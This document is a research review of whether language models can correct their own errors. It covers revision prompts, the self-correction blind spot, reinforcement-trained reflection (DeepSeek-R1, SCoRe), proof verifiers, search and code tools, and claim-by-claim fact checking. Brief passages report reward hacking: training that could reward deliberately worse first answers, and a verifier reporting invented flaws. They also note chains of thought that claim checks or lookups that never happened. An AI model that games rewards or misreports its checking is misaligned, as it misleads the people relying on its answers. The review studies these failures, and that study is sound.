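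Within BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the average gain across models tended to be larger on tasks whose answers are easier to check (rank correlation 0.65) and on tasks that need more reasoning (0.54). Recommending films, which scored low on both, showed little or no gain. Two language models rated the tasks on these properties, and Stav and colleagues treat the ratings as indicative only. They also did not compare revision with self-consistency, so the puzzle results show that a second pass beats a single answer, but not that it is the best use of the extra computation.

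### Prompt wording and the choice to revise

Zhang ran a broader test of 29 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on three sets of questions. BoolQ contains yes/no questions about a passage, GSM8K contains school maths problems, and Corr2Cause contains questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Not every model has a result on every set.

| | Model results | Accuracy fell after revision |
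|---|---|---|
| **BoolQ** | 28 | 20 |
| **GSM8K** | 28 | 10 |
| **Corr2Cause** | 26 | 9 |

Some of the changes were very large. On Corr2Cause, one Qwen model went from 56.1 to 83.7 percent and another from 81.7 to 40.4. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4 to 43.0 percent by correcting 381 wrong answers and spoiling 44 right ones. But 17.4 percent is a suspiciously low start, because the older (though larger) Llama-2 model in the Huang experiment got 62 percent of a sample of the same test right on its first try. Zhang's first prompt may not have drawn out the best answer Llama-3.1-8B could give. Kamoi and colleagues found the same fault in Self-Refine. If so, much of the gain comes from giving the model another chance to work the problem properly.

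Zhang also tested 11 models on BoolQ with five revision prompts, keeping the first answers fixed. The prompts ranged from strongly encouraging the model to keep its answer, through neutrally asking it to double-check, to strongly encouraging it to change the answer. All five lowered accuracy on average, and the neutral prompt lowered it the least. The more forceful prompts to change the answer added more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

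When a user asks "Are you sure?", the question contains no argument or evidence, but a model can easily treat it as a hint that its answer is wrong. The closest results here come from Zhang's switching prompts and the instruction to "find problems" in the Huang experiment, which apply similar pressure and both led models to abandon correct answers. Neither experiment used the words "Are you sure?" or staged a conversation with a doubtful user, so their figures do not estimate how often a chatbot would change its answer when questioned. They do give users reason to treat a reversal alone, after a bare challenge, as poor evidence that the first answer was wrong.

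Zhang trained a gate, a small separate program, so that the model would revise only the answers that look doubtful. The gate uses features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence in it, to predict whether revision would help. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8 percent with its first answers, 72.3 percent when it revised all of them, and 86.0 percent when it revised only those the gate selected. But for the Qwen model that gained 27.6 points on Corr2Cause, using the gate left accuracy at 56.1 percent and lost the whole gain.

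Zhang then had the system choose one of three policies for each model and test: never revise, always revise, or use the gate. The chosen policy still did worse than the first answers in 10 of the 82 cases.

Zhang rightly calls the gate results exploratory. The surviving records do not link every result to the settings that produced it, or show that every gate was tested on questions it had not trained on. Training on the test questions would inflate a gate's measured performance. Zhang could recompute accuracy before and after revision from complete paired records in only two cases, both on GSM8K.

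One of those two cases also shows how the effect of a scoring rule can be mistaken for model behaviour. OLMo-3-7B got the same 533 answers right before and after revision, with no flips. The system kept the first answer unless the model wrote an explicit instruction to change it, and in 432 cases it kept the answer by default because the model had written no usable decision. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well OLMo reviewed its answers.

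### Correcting one's own error and someone else's

A model that leaves an error in place may lack the knowledge to fix it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these cases by presenting the same error either in the user's message or as something the model has just written. In the simplest example, a model corrected the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 when it came from the user, but stopped without correcting it when the statement appeared as its own earlier output.

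Tsui defines the blind spot as one minus the ratio of a model's success rate on errors in its own text to its success rate on the same errors from a user. The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 non-reasoning models. At that average, a model that corrects 60 of 100 errors from a user would correct about 21 of the same errors in its own text. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4 percent.

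Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average, without any further training. The training data may explain this, since the usual examples of good answers rarely show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. However, every item in these tests contained an error, so the 89.3 percent figure measures only recovery from errors. Adding "Wait" to every answer would also prompt the model to doubt its correct ones.

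Most of the errors were also planted. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected in their own answers, and showed them to the same models as if they came from a user. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. For the errors they caught, the models had the knowledge but had not used it. The rest are ambiguous, though missing knowledge is a plausible explanation for many. The blind spot is real, but fixing it would probably correct only a small part of the errors models make unaided.

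The design also cannot show whether the difference comes from who wrote the error or from where it appears, because an error from the user always comes with a fresh turn in which to reply. Chain-of-Verification is consistent with both explanations, since it removes the draft and starts afresh.

### Telling the model that it failed

An outside signal that an answer is wrong should make correction much easier. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, provided that signal on an open-ended task. They asked eight leading models of the time to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents, not the tempting 10. A valid new item needed one tempting wrong answer and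 one right answer, and could not copy a published item.

Three language models judged the items, and the model under test then reflected on its failures and tried again. Only 59 of 256 first attempts, or 23 percent, were valid. After reflection the share rose to 44 percent, but it could not have fallen, because only failed items were retried. The model repaired about 27 percent of its failures, hardly more than the 23 percent success rate of its first attempts.

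When a second attempt failed, it broke the same kind of rule 85 percent of the time, compared with the 75 percent expected by chance given how common each failure was. One model wrote that it must not copy from the test, and then copied the same item again. Telling the model to try again worked about as well as two of the three forms of reflection. The third, in which the model explained the failure, worked somewhat better. Models marketed for their reasoning had no advantage. Language models and human raters agreed only moderately in their judgments, but noise in the judging would not easily explain why reflection did so little better than another try.

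In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave eight small models the right answers to questions they had got wrong, and had each model write itself hints that did not reveal those answers. The models then tried the questions again with the hints. Overall accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 points, even though retrying only the wrong answers could not turn right answers into wrong ones. Gains were smaller when hints were longer, often because the models had started to repeat themselves or ramble.

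Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that fails when shown the right answer is unlikely to succeed without it. This is a reasonable inference, but writing a useful hint is a different skill from finding a mistake. A person can see where a calculation went wrong and still explain it badly. They also tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters (weights), far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

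### How far the results apply to facts

Most of these experiments used puzzles, arithmetic or questions about a supplied passage. Even BoolQ, whose yes/no questions resemble general-knowledge questions, provides the text that contains the answer. In all these cases, the prompt contains what the model needs to check its answer, which is rarely true when someone asks for a date or a birthplace.

The logic puzzles are therefore a poor guide to how well models check facts. They show that models can find their own errors when a check takes a few mechanical steps. School maths is a somewhat closer comparison because checking a solution can take as much reasoning as finding it, although the problem still supplies the information. When models reviewed their maths without being given the known answers, those that already did well gained little or nothing, and sometimes got worse. The only direct test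 of recalled facts in the Huang experiment used 100 questions, too few to measure a small effect, but it gives no sign that a general request to review helps.

Chain-of-Verification is the best evidence that self-critique can improve factual answers, but it also shows the limits of self-critique. In the biography test, it did better than Perplexity, a product that searches the web, on more common facts, but worse on very rare ones. This fits the theory that separate questions can help a model recall a fact it knows but overlooked in its draft, but not one it never learned. For example, a model that has read about both dates of the Battle of the Boyne may well give the right one when asked separately, without seeing 12 July in its draft.

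## Experiments on long reasoning and trained self-correction

In the experiments described so far, models reviewed their answers because they were prompted to. Developers can also train a model to recheck its work unprompted, or to revise better when asked. Such training needs answers that a program or another model can score, so most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming.

### How rechecking emerges from training

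Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) described the best-known example in *DeepSeek-R1*. The Chinese company DeepSeek started with a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and trained it on problems in maths, programming and logic to produce R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 responses to each problem. A program gave credit for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places, but did not score the reasoning itself.

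Training then made the responses that scored above average for their problem more likely. Each response's weight is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and format is ignored, each right response gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Anything common in the right responses also becomes more likely, including a recheck that caught a mistake. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

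As training went on, the model's responses grew steadily longer, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. At one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the model is solving an equation with nested square roots when it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation. The excerpt ends before the model reaches an answer, so it doesn't show whether restarting corrected a mistake.

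R1-Zero was given no examples of rechecking during this training, but its base model may already have picked up the habit. The base model was trained on a great deal of maths and code, along with web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. Rewarding right answers may then have amplified the habit. The released model, R1, was also trained on thousands of example chains of reasoning in a conversational style.

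Other developers soon released models trained in similar ways, including Mistral's Magistral and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A later version of R1 reached 90.0 percent on AIME 2024 in tests by Kang and colleagues. By late 2025, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) considered such competitions saturated. They pointed out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that rewarding a correct final answer also rewards flawed reasoning that happens to reach it, and that this kind of reward cannot score proofs. Models trained this way often called invalid proofs valid, even when the flaws were obvious.

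### Training the second attempt

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models directly to revise their own answers. Before this training, when Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reviewed its answers to 500 competition maths problems, it corrected 23 of them and changed 79 from right to wrong.

Training the model on examples of successful corrections made self-correction worse, because the model changed even more right answers to wrong ones. When the examples also included right answers left unchanged, it mostly learned to leave every answer unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts tended toward the same result, because a model gets the same reward for repeating a right first answer as for correcting a wrong one.

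The method that Kumar and colleagues developed, SCoRe, avoids this in two stages. In Stage I, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. This preserves a supply of ordinary mistakes to practise on. In Stage II, both attempts earn 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the second also earns a bonus of

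*α* × (*r*₂ − *r*₁)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two scores and *α* is a positive constant, ideally above 1. With *α* at 10, a second attempt earns 11 for correcting a mistake, 1 for keeping a right answer, 0 for staying wrong and −10 for spoiling a right answer.

With these numbers, a wrong answer followed by a correction earns 11 in total and two right answers earn only 2, so a model can earn more by getting its first answer wrong. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, report that they have seen training increase the reward earned for correction by making first answers worse. SCoRe shows little sign of this. Its first attempts improved on maths and fell by 1.3 points on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

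| | Accuracy, before and after revision | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maths, original model** | 52.6 → 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| **Maths, after SCoRe** | 60.0 → 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| **Programming, original model** | 53.7 → 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| **Programming, after SCoRe** | 52.4 → 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

(The last two columns are percentages of all problems. The programming results come from Gemini 1.0 Pro.)

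Kumar and colleagues report that training improved the effect of revision on maths accuracy by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Of that improvement, 14.4 points come from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones. The share of right answers spoiled fell from 30 percent to about 2, while the share of wrong answers repaired rose from about 10 percent to 14.5. On programming, most of the gain of about 9 points comes from repairing more wrong answers.

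The second pass also raised accuracy more than self-consistency, which takes a vote among independent answers. With 32 solutions per maths problem, voting raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the solutions as first attempts and the other half as revisions raised it by 10.5 points. By contrast, training the model only to answer well in one attempt gave slightly better first answers, at 61.8 percent accuracy, but revision then lowered accuracy to 59.4 percent.

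SCoRe teaches a model to respond to one instruction, that its answer might contain an error, but this doesn't necessarily teach it to tell a good objection from a bad one. Abbasloo and Cheng applied SCoRe to two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, then gave them arguments against their answers. The average accuracy of first answers rose from 53.3 to 55.3 percent for Qwen and from 27.0 to 32.9 percent for Gemma, but the models still gave up right answers about as often as before the training.

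Abbasloo and Cheng's alternative has the model answer, argue against its answer in a separate context, judge whether that argument is right, and answer again. A program scores both the judgment and the answers. In a comparison where every model judged the same answer and opposing argument, models trained this way kept a right answer against a wrong argument 45 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 31 percent for rival methods, including SCoRe. However, they also accepted right arguments less often, at 70 to 80 percent compared with 84 to 99 percent. An independent comparison would be useful, since Abbasloo and Cheng were testing their own method. Still, the result suggests that learning to revise an answer and learning when to keep it are partly separate skills.

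### Training a model to grade its own proofs

A proof has no final answer to compare with an answer key, so DeepSeek first trained a verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound with minor gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and the verifier received a higher reward the closer its score was to theirs.

This left a loophole, because the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score while reporting a flaw that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker, a "meta-verifier", to test whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. When they added the meta-verifier's feedback to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss in scoring accuracy. The meta-verifier supplied those quality ratings, so they are not independent evidence.

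The model that writes the proofs had a similar weakness. It could improve a proof when the verifier pointed out faults, but when asked to assess its own work in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct. Training therefore also rewarded accurate self-assessment. The proof's score counts for 76 percent of the reward. The other 24 percent depends on whether the model's score for its own proof matches the verifier's and whether its analysis is sound. A fundamentally flawed proof that the model rates as perfect gets a reward of 0. The same proof with an accurate account of its flaws gets 0.24, and a complete proof that the model recognises as complete gets 1.

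The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs. However, the system started with 64 proofs per problem, wrote 64 analyses of each, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Because the scores combine the effects of verification and a very large search, they do not isolate the benefit of training the model to assess itself.

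A simpler test comes closer. On 31 problems considered for the 2024 Olympiad, the model revised a single proof up to seven times using only its own analysis, and average proof quality rose substantially with more attempts. But DeepSeek's verifier graded the proofs, and the model had learned to satisfy that verifier. Neither test covered facts outside mathematics.

### How much rechecking adds to a chain of thought

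Kang and colleagues tested whether rechecking accounts for the accuracy of long chains of reasoning. They used eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, and each model produced 3,427 chains on five sets of maths problems.

The researchers split every chain into lines and had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, mark each line that gave an answer or was only a trivial step away from one. A separate program judged whether the answers were right. Human reviewers checked 426 of the marked answers and accepted 94 percent.

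More than 90 percent of reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong, and usually less than 2 percent changed a wrong answer to a right one. These percentages count each step from one candidate answer to the next, which makes correction look rarer than it is. If a chain of reasoning gives a wrong answer, corrects it and then repeats the right one eight times, it counts as one correction and eight confirmations, even though rechecking fixed the answer.

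The accuracy figures do not have this problem. Across the eight models, reflection after the first candidate added between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points.

| | First candidate right | Final answer right | Fall in errors | Tokens spent after first candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 29% |
| **Magistral Small** | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 41% |
| **gpt-oss-20b** | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 21% |
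| **DeepSeek-R1-0528** | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 30% |
| **MiMo-7B-RL** | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% | 20% |
| **R1-0528-Qwen3-8B** | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% | 25% |
| **R1-Distill-Qwen-7B** | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | 15% |
| **R1-Distill-Llama-8B** | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% | 17% |

(Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The last two columns are calculations from the published averages.)

The gains look larger as a share of the errors that were left to fix. Reflection removed nearly a fifth of Qwen3-8B's errors, though it used 29 percent of the tokens.

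Although rechecking adds little, training on long chains helps a lot, mostly because it improves models' first answers. Kang and colleagues took chains in which the right answer appeared more than six times and cut them off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then trained two ordinary models on each version, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Models trained on the longest chains beat those trained on the shortest by about 4 points. When the chains came from Qwen3-8B, better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain and reflection for 0.3. When they came from DeepSeek-R1, better first answers still contributed more, with 2.65 points compared with 1.15 for reflection.

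Another version of the experiment varied the share of training chains that contained a successful correction, from none to all. Final accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points, with no trend, and the models became no better at correcting wrong candidate answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflection exposes a model to several ways of solving the same problem, which improves its first try. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

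Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In two models, it improved first answers by 7.7 and 4.6 points but increased the contribution of reflection by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. This fits what happened to SCoRe without its special stages and bonus. Rewarding right answers mostly improves first attempts unless developers also reward correction separately.

### Evidence that rechecking corrects errors

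Some individual gains were larger than the averages. On Olympiad Bench, which has 675 competition problems, Magistral's accuracy rose 8.6 points, from 68.9 percent for its first candidate answer to 77.5 percent for its final answer. Qwen3-8B cut its error rate from 7.8 to 2.6 percent on the easier problems of Math500, but its accuracy rose only 0.4 points on the much harder AIME 2024.

Some of these apparent corrections may come from mistakes in marking the answers. Reviewers rejected 6 percent of the marked answers, and an intermediate value wrongly marked as an answer would look like an error that the model later fixed. This matters most on Math500, where the apparent error rate was only 7.8 percent.

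Stopping a model before it reflects gives better evidence than comparing its first and final answers. Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it reached a candidate answer. Average accuracy fell by 3.8 points, and the reasoning chains became 29.9 percent shorter. The loss was 3.3 points on Olympiad Bench and 3.0 on Math500, about half of what the comparison of first and final answers implied. Rechecking therefore seems to correct errors, although the detector may also have stopped some chains too early.

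The experiment also does not count any check made before the first candidate answer as reflection. Suppose a model calculating a train's arrival time treats 90 minutes as 0.9 hours, then corrects the mistake before giving its first answer. Under this definition, the correction counts as forward reasoning. If strong models catch most of their mistakes at that stage, their first answers will look good and later reflection will appear to add little.

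On AIME, which had the hardest problems, models reached their first candidate answer later in the reasoning chain and rechecked it fewer times. Kang and colleagues read this as a mismatch between effort and difficulty, but it may also hint that more of the checking happened earlier. All eight models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

### Rechecking without an error to find

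A reasoning model may keep checking because its reasoning conflicts with its initial guess. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured these guesses by making a model answer each question 64 times without reasoning. They then let it reason normally. On tests of letter counting, logic and competition maths, its reasoning was 21 to 43 percent longer for the half of the questions where the initial guesses were further from the reasoned answer.

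Harder questions might produce both wrong first guesses and long chains of reasoning, so Dang and colleagues tested whether the guesses themselves lengthen the chains. They deleted the question from the prompt once the model had reached an answer, leaving only its own reasoning. The text after that point shrank by 31 to 53 percent, while accuracy stayed roughly the same. In another experiment, they trained guesses into the model. Wrong guesses made the chains longer, and correct ones made them shorter. A model can therefore write "wait" because its answer conflicts with its first guess, rather than because it has found a flaw.

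In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) noticed that models tended to assign a lower probability to the first word of a reflection when the reflection only affirmed earlier steps. They therefore blocked "wait" whenever its probability fell below a threshold. This shortened outputs by 8.4 to 18.7 percent across five models, with almost no change in accuracy. Compared with the 3.8-point loss from stopping at the first candidate, this result suggests that much rechecking can be cut, but only if the useful part is kept.

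### Longer reasoning and errors of fact

The quick guesses also allow a comparison of the same model with its thinking skipped and with its thinking in full.

| Percentage right, thinking skipped and in full | Letter counting | Logic questions | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 55.8 → 99.2 | 29.4 → 54.0 | 3.3 → 76.7 |
| **QwQ-32B** | 36.8 → 92.6 | 29.7 → 51.6 | 0.0 → 73.3 |
| **R1-Distill-Qwen-14B** | 17.3 → 73.3 | 24.9 → 27.2 | 0.0 → 63.3 |

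Most of the gains are very large, but they reflect everything that reasoning contributes, not just checking. They may also overstate the benefit of reasoning, because developers trained these models to think before answering and the experiment prevented them from doing so. None of the three tests mainly measures recall.

Guo and colleagues provide much weaker evidence on recall. R1-Zero answered 30.3 percent of the questions correctly in SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, and the finished R1 answered 30.1 percent correctly, while the model's competitive programming rating rose from 1,444 to 2,029. Further training on reasoning therefore did not improve recall. But all of these versions wrote out their reasoning and they learned from different data, so comparing them cannot show how thinking affects factual errors. Testing that would require asking the same model the same factual questions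 with thinking on and off, without a search engine, and counting errors and abstentions separately.

Long reasoning is likely to bring smaller gains for facts than for maths. A longer chain of reasoning can derive the answer to a maths problem but, like rereading, it cannot supply a birthday that is missing from the model's weights. R1-Zero's training also rewarded performance on maths, code and logic, so it did not specifically reward checks that caught false dates.

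Reasoning can still help with facts that are linked to others. If a model recalls that someone died in 1950 at the age of 72, it can work out that the person was born in 1877 or 1878 and reject a birth date of 1887. But longer reasoning can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as when a model treats the 12 July parades as confirmation of its wrong date for the Battle of the Boyne.

### What a written chain can show

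A chain of thought shows which answers the model wrote down, in what order, and whether the last one differs from the first. A reader can also repeat any calculation it contains.

A model's statement that its answer is correct is weak evidence that it checked the answer. Liu and colleagues print part of a chain of reasoning about arranging three maths books and five English books on a shelf so that each group stays together. The model multiplies 6 × 3! × 5! to get 4,320 and adds, "Yes, that's correct." The multiplication is correct, but the number of arrangements is 2 × 3! × 5!, or 1,440. Readers can't tell from the comment whether the model checked the arithmetic, the method or neither.

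A written check may also have no influence on the answer. Dang and colleagues cite earlier work in which altering sentences in the reasoning chain typically had little effect on the final answer, and other work in which models produced explanations for answers they had already reached. Experiments that stop a chain or remove part of it are therefore more informative than reading one, because a drop in accuracy without the recheck shows that the recheck had an effect.

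A chain of reasoning can also describe a check that never happened. A model with no access to tools can write that it has looked up the Battle of the Boyne in an encyclopedia, even though it has looked nothing up. A log of the search request and the page that came back would be evidence of a lookup.

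## Experiments in which tools do the checking

To test whether tools improve a model's answers, researchers compare its first answers with the ones it gives after searching the web or running a program. A search log isn't enough for this, because it only confirms that a lookup happened.

### A search engine in the second pass

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this check. The model first answers from memory. It then receives the prompt "What's the problem with the above answer?", along with worked examples of how to consider whether an answer is plausible and whether it is true. To test the answer's truth, the model writes a search query. A program sends the query to Google, opens the top result and adds up to 400 characters of it to the prompt. The model can search up to seven times before it finishes its critique and writes a new answer. The cycle repeats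 up to three times and stops early if the answer no longer changes.

For comparison, Gou and colleagues kept the same prompt but removed the search engine, so the model had to write the evidence itself. They used 500 questions from each of three sets: AmbigNQ (general knowledge), TriviaQA (trivia) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts).

| Percentage right | First answer | Revised without search | Revised with search |
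|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT, AmbigNQ** | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| **ChatGPT, TriviaQA** | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| **ChatGPT, HotpotQA** | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 |
| **text-davinci-003, AmbigNQ** | 44.2 | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| **text-davinci-003, TriviaQA** | 67.4 | 67.3 | 72.7 |
| **text-davinci-003, HotpotQA** | 33.7 | 34.9 | 38.7 |

Gou and colleagues collected these results between January and April 2023, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The last two columns still allow a fair comparison because they differ only in the use of the search engine, and scores were higher with search in every case. But search was not always worth the extra work. On TriviaQA, taking the most common of ten ChatGPT answers scored 75.4 percent without it.

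Revising with search also made some right answers wrong. When the researchers used the answer key to revise only wrong answers, ChatGPT reached 69.6 percent on AmbigNQ, compared with 62.0 percent with ordinary revision. The gap suggests that ordinary revision corrected about 37 percent of its wrong answers and made about 15 percent of its right ones wrong. Some of the latter may still have been right but marked wrong, because an answer had to match the key's wording exactly.

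### Whether the tool or the correction helped

In the table above, the model could search when it revised but not when it first answered, so the gain may show only that search helps. Kamoi and colleagues therefore argue that a fair test of correction must start from the best first answer the model could give with the same resources. Systems that search only after drafting, such as RARR, don't meet that requirement, but researchers can still test whether their final text is better than what other methods produce.

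Gou and colleagues also let the model use a search engine both to write its first answer and to check it. They generated the first answer with ReAct, a method in which the model searches while it works out an answer, and then applied CRITIC to that answer.

| Percentage right | First answer with search | Revised with search |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT, AmbigNQ** | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| **ChatGPT, TriviaQA** | 63.7 | 75.5 |
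| **ChatGPT, HotpotQA** | 39.1 | 37.9 |
| **text-davinci-003, AmbigNQ** | 47.6 | 51.4 |
| **text-davinci-003, TriviaQA** | 64.4 | 71.2 |
| **text-davinci-003, HotpotQA** | 34.9 | 37.3 |

When the model could also search while writing its first answer, revision still helped in five of the six cases. On TriviaQA, however, ChatGPT's first answers scored 9.2 points lower with search than from memory, so most of its later gain only made up for that loss. The final scores were within 2.4 points of those in the first table, so searching during the first pass added little.

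In all six cases, models did better when they answered from memory and then searched than when they searched while answering. This may be because a draft gives the model something specific to look up, which Kamoi and colleagues list among the conditions that favour correction. However, CRITIC could search in up to three rounds, so extra searches may account for part of its lead. Newer models, which developers often train to use search, may not show the same pattern. A better test would give current models the same number of searches before the draft, after it, or split between the two.

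### What running a program establishes

Kamoi and colleagues consider it fair to use a code interpreter only for feedback, because a program cannot run until the model has written it. In CRITIC's maths tests, the model wrote a Python program for each problem. The interpreter returned an error message or the program's result, and the model could then revise the program up to four times.

On GSM8K, a school maths test, ChatGPT's score rose from 72.5 to 78.2 percent with feedback from the interpreter and to 77.0 percent without it. On TabMWP, whose problems involve tables, its score rose from 75.0 to 89.0 percent with feedback and to 87.0 percent without. Most of the gain therefore came from another attempt at the program. On SVAMP, a third test, text-davinci-003's score fell from 84.0 to 80.7 percent whether or not it saw the interpreter's output.

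The interpreter probably added so little because an error message only helps when a program crashes. Suppose someone drives 60 km at 30 km/h and another 60 km at 60 km/h, and asks for the average speed. A program that averages the two speeds runs without an error message and returns 45 km/h. The right answer is 40 km/h, because the whole trip is 120 km and takes three hours.

Tests with known answers can expose such mistakes, but only in the cases they cover. The faulty program would pass a test in which both halves of the trip have the same speed. If the model also writes the tests, it may repeat the same mistake in them.

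### What a proof checker establishes

A proof checker can guarantee that a theorem holds in every case it covers. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, a mathematician or a model writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language. A small core program then checks each step against fixed logical rules. If a step fails, Lean reports what remains to be proved, and the model can use that report in its next attempt. If every step passes, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms, even if the model that wrote the proof is unreliable.

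The guarantee applies only to the formal statement. For example, Lean accepts a proof that 3 − 5 = 0 in the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because it defines their subtraction to stop at zero. The proof is valid, but anyone who reads the minus sign in the usual way will draw a false conclusion.

A theorem can also be true because its assumptions contradict each other. Suppose a model formalises a claim about flat triangles but mistakenly assumes that their angles add up to 200 degrees. No such triangle exists, so Lean would accept a valid proof of any claim about them. Asking for one example that meets every assumption is a useful precaution, in addition to comparing the formal statement with the original claim.

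### Checking a passage claim by claim

Most factual claims can't be settled by a calculation or a proof, so a system has to look for evidence. Suppose a model writes:

*William III defeated James II at the Battle of the Boyne on 12 July 1690. He was born in The Hague, and the victory made him king of England.*

The system first splits the passage into claims and rewrites each one to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "he" with "William III". It then searches for evidence on each claim and judges whether the evidence supports it.

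| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| William III defeated James II at the Battle of the Boyne. | Histories of the battle agree. | Supported |
| The Battle of the Boyne took place on 12 July 1690. | The date was 1 July in the Julian calendar and 11 July in the Gregorian. | Contradicted |
| William III was born in The Hague. | Biographies agree. | Supported |
| The victory at the Boyne made William III king of England. | He became king in 1689. | Contradicted |

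The last step is revision: *William III defeated James II at the Battle of the Boyne on 1 July 1690 in the Julian calendar. He was born in The Hague, and had been king of England since 1689.*

The system can make mistakes before it searches. If it took "he" to mean James II, who was born in London, it would find an error in a true sentence. Splitting can also hide an error. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that the pieces may be true and still misrepresent the original. If the system split the last claim into "William III won at the Boyne" and "William III was king of England", both would pass, and the false claim that one caused the other would not be checked.

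The best-known system of this kind is SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024. It follows these steps through to the verdict, running up to five searches per claim, and then scores the text instead of revising it. It also discards claims irrelevant to the question.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared SAFE with human raters on 786 claims from biographies. Three people with full internet access checked each claim, and SAFE agreed with the majority 84.5 percent of the time. SAFE took about 28 minutes and cost about 49 cents per biography. The researchers' own system, BAFE, checks Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only if that fails. It agreed with the raters 89.3 percent of the time and cost about 7 cents per biography.

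These agreement rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the claims were true. BAFE rated 94.5 percent of the claims in GPT-4o's 100-word biographies as supported. If that figure is right, a program that approved every claim in those biographies would be correct more often than either system agreed with the raters.

### A harder test, and its answer key

Biographies are fairly easy to check because a single page often states the fact. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) instead used a test of 621 claims from 15 long research reports written by AI systems, in which a claim may depend on details scattered across several papers.

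SAFE gave the right verdict on 55.9 percent of the claims. About 60 percent were supported, so approving every claim would have been slightly more accurate. The researchers' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, was right 83.4 percent of the time with GPT-4.1, the model SAFE also used, and 87.2 percent with GPT-5.

DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and summarises them. It then queries each document for details that the summary left out, and searches again if the evidence is too thin. With GPT-4.1 this costs $1.16 per claim, so checking a report with hundreds of claims costs hundreds of dollars. Checking claims in groups of ten lowers the cost to $0.21 per claim, but accuracy falls to 76.3 percent.

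The answer key may be biased towards DeepFact-Eval because the system influenced the labels later used to score it. When its verdict differed from a label, human experts compared the evidence and could change the label. DeepFact-Eval scored 84.6 percent on SciFact, an existing set of scientific claims. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues raised this to an estimated 94.7 percent after reviewing the cases where its verdicts differed from SciFact's labels. Such a review can only raise the score, because it leaves out cases where the verdict and the label were both wrong.

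The experts needed help too. To test them, the researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest, and 120 of these contained planted errors. Working alone, experts with published research in the field judged only 60.8 percent correctly. They made 56 mistakes, and since only 23 of the claims were true, they must have approved at least 33 false ones.

The experts then saw an AI checker's verdicts and evidence. They corrected their answers on 32 of the 40 claims that they had got wrong and the checker had got right. They switched to the wrong answer on 4 of the 23 claims that they had got right and the checker had got wrong. After two more rounds with stronger checkers, their accuracy reached 90.9 percent. They were evidently much better at judging evidence they were given than at finding it themselves.

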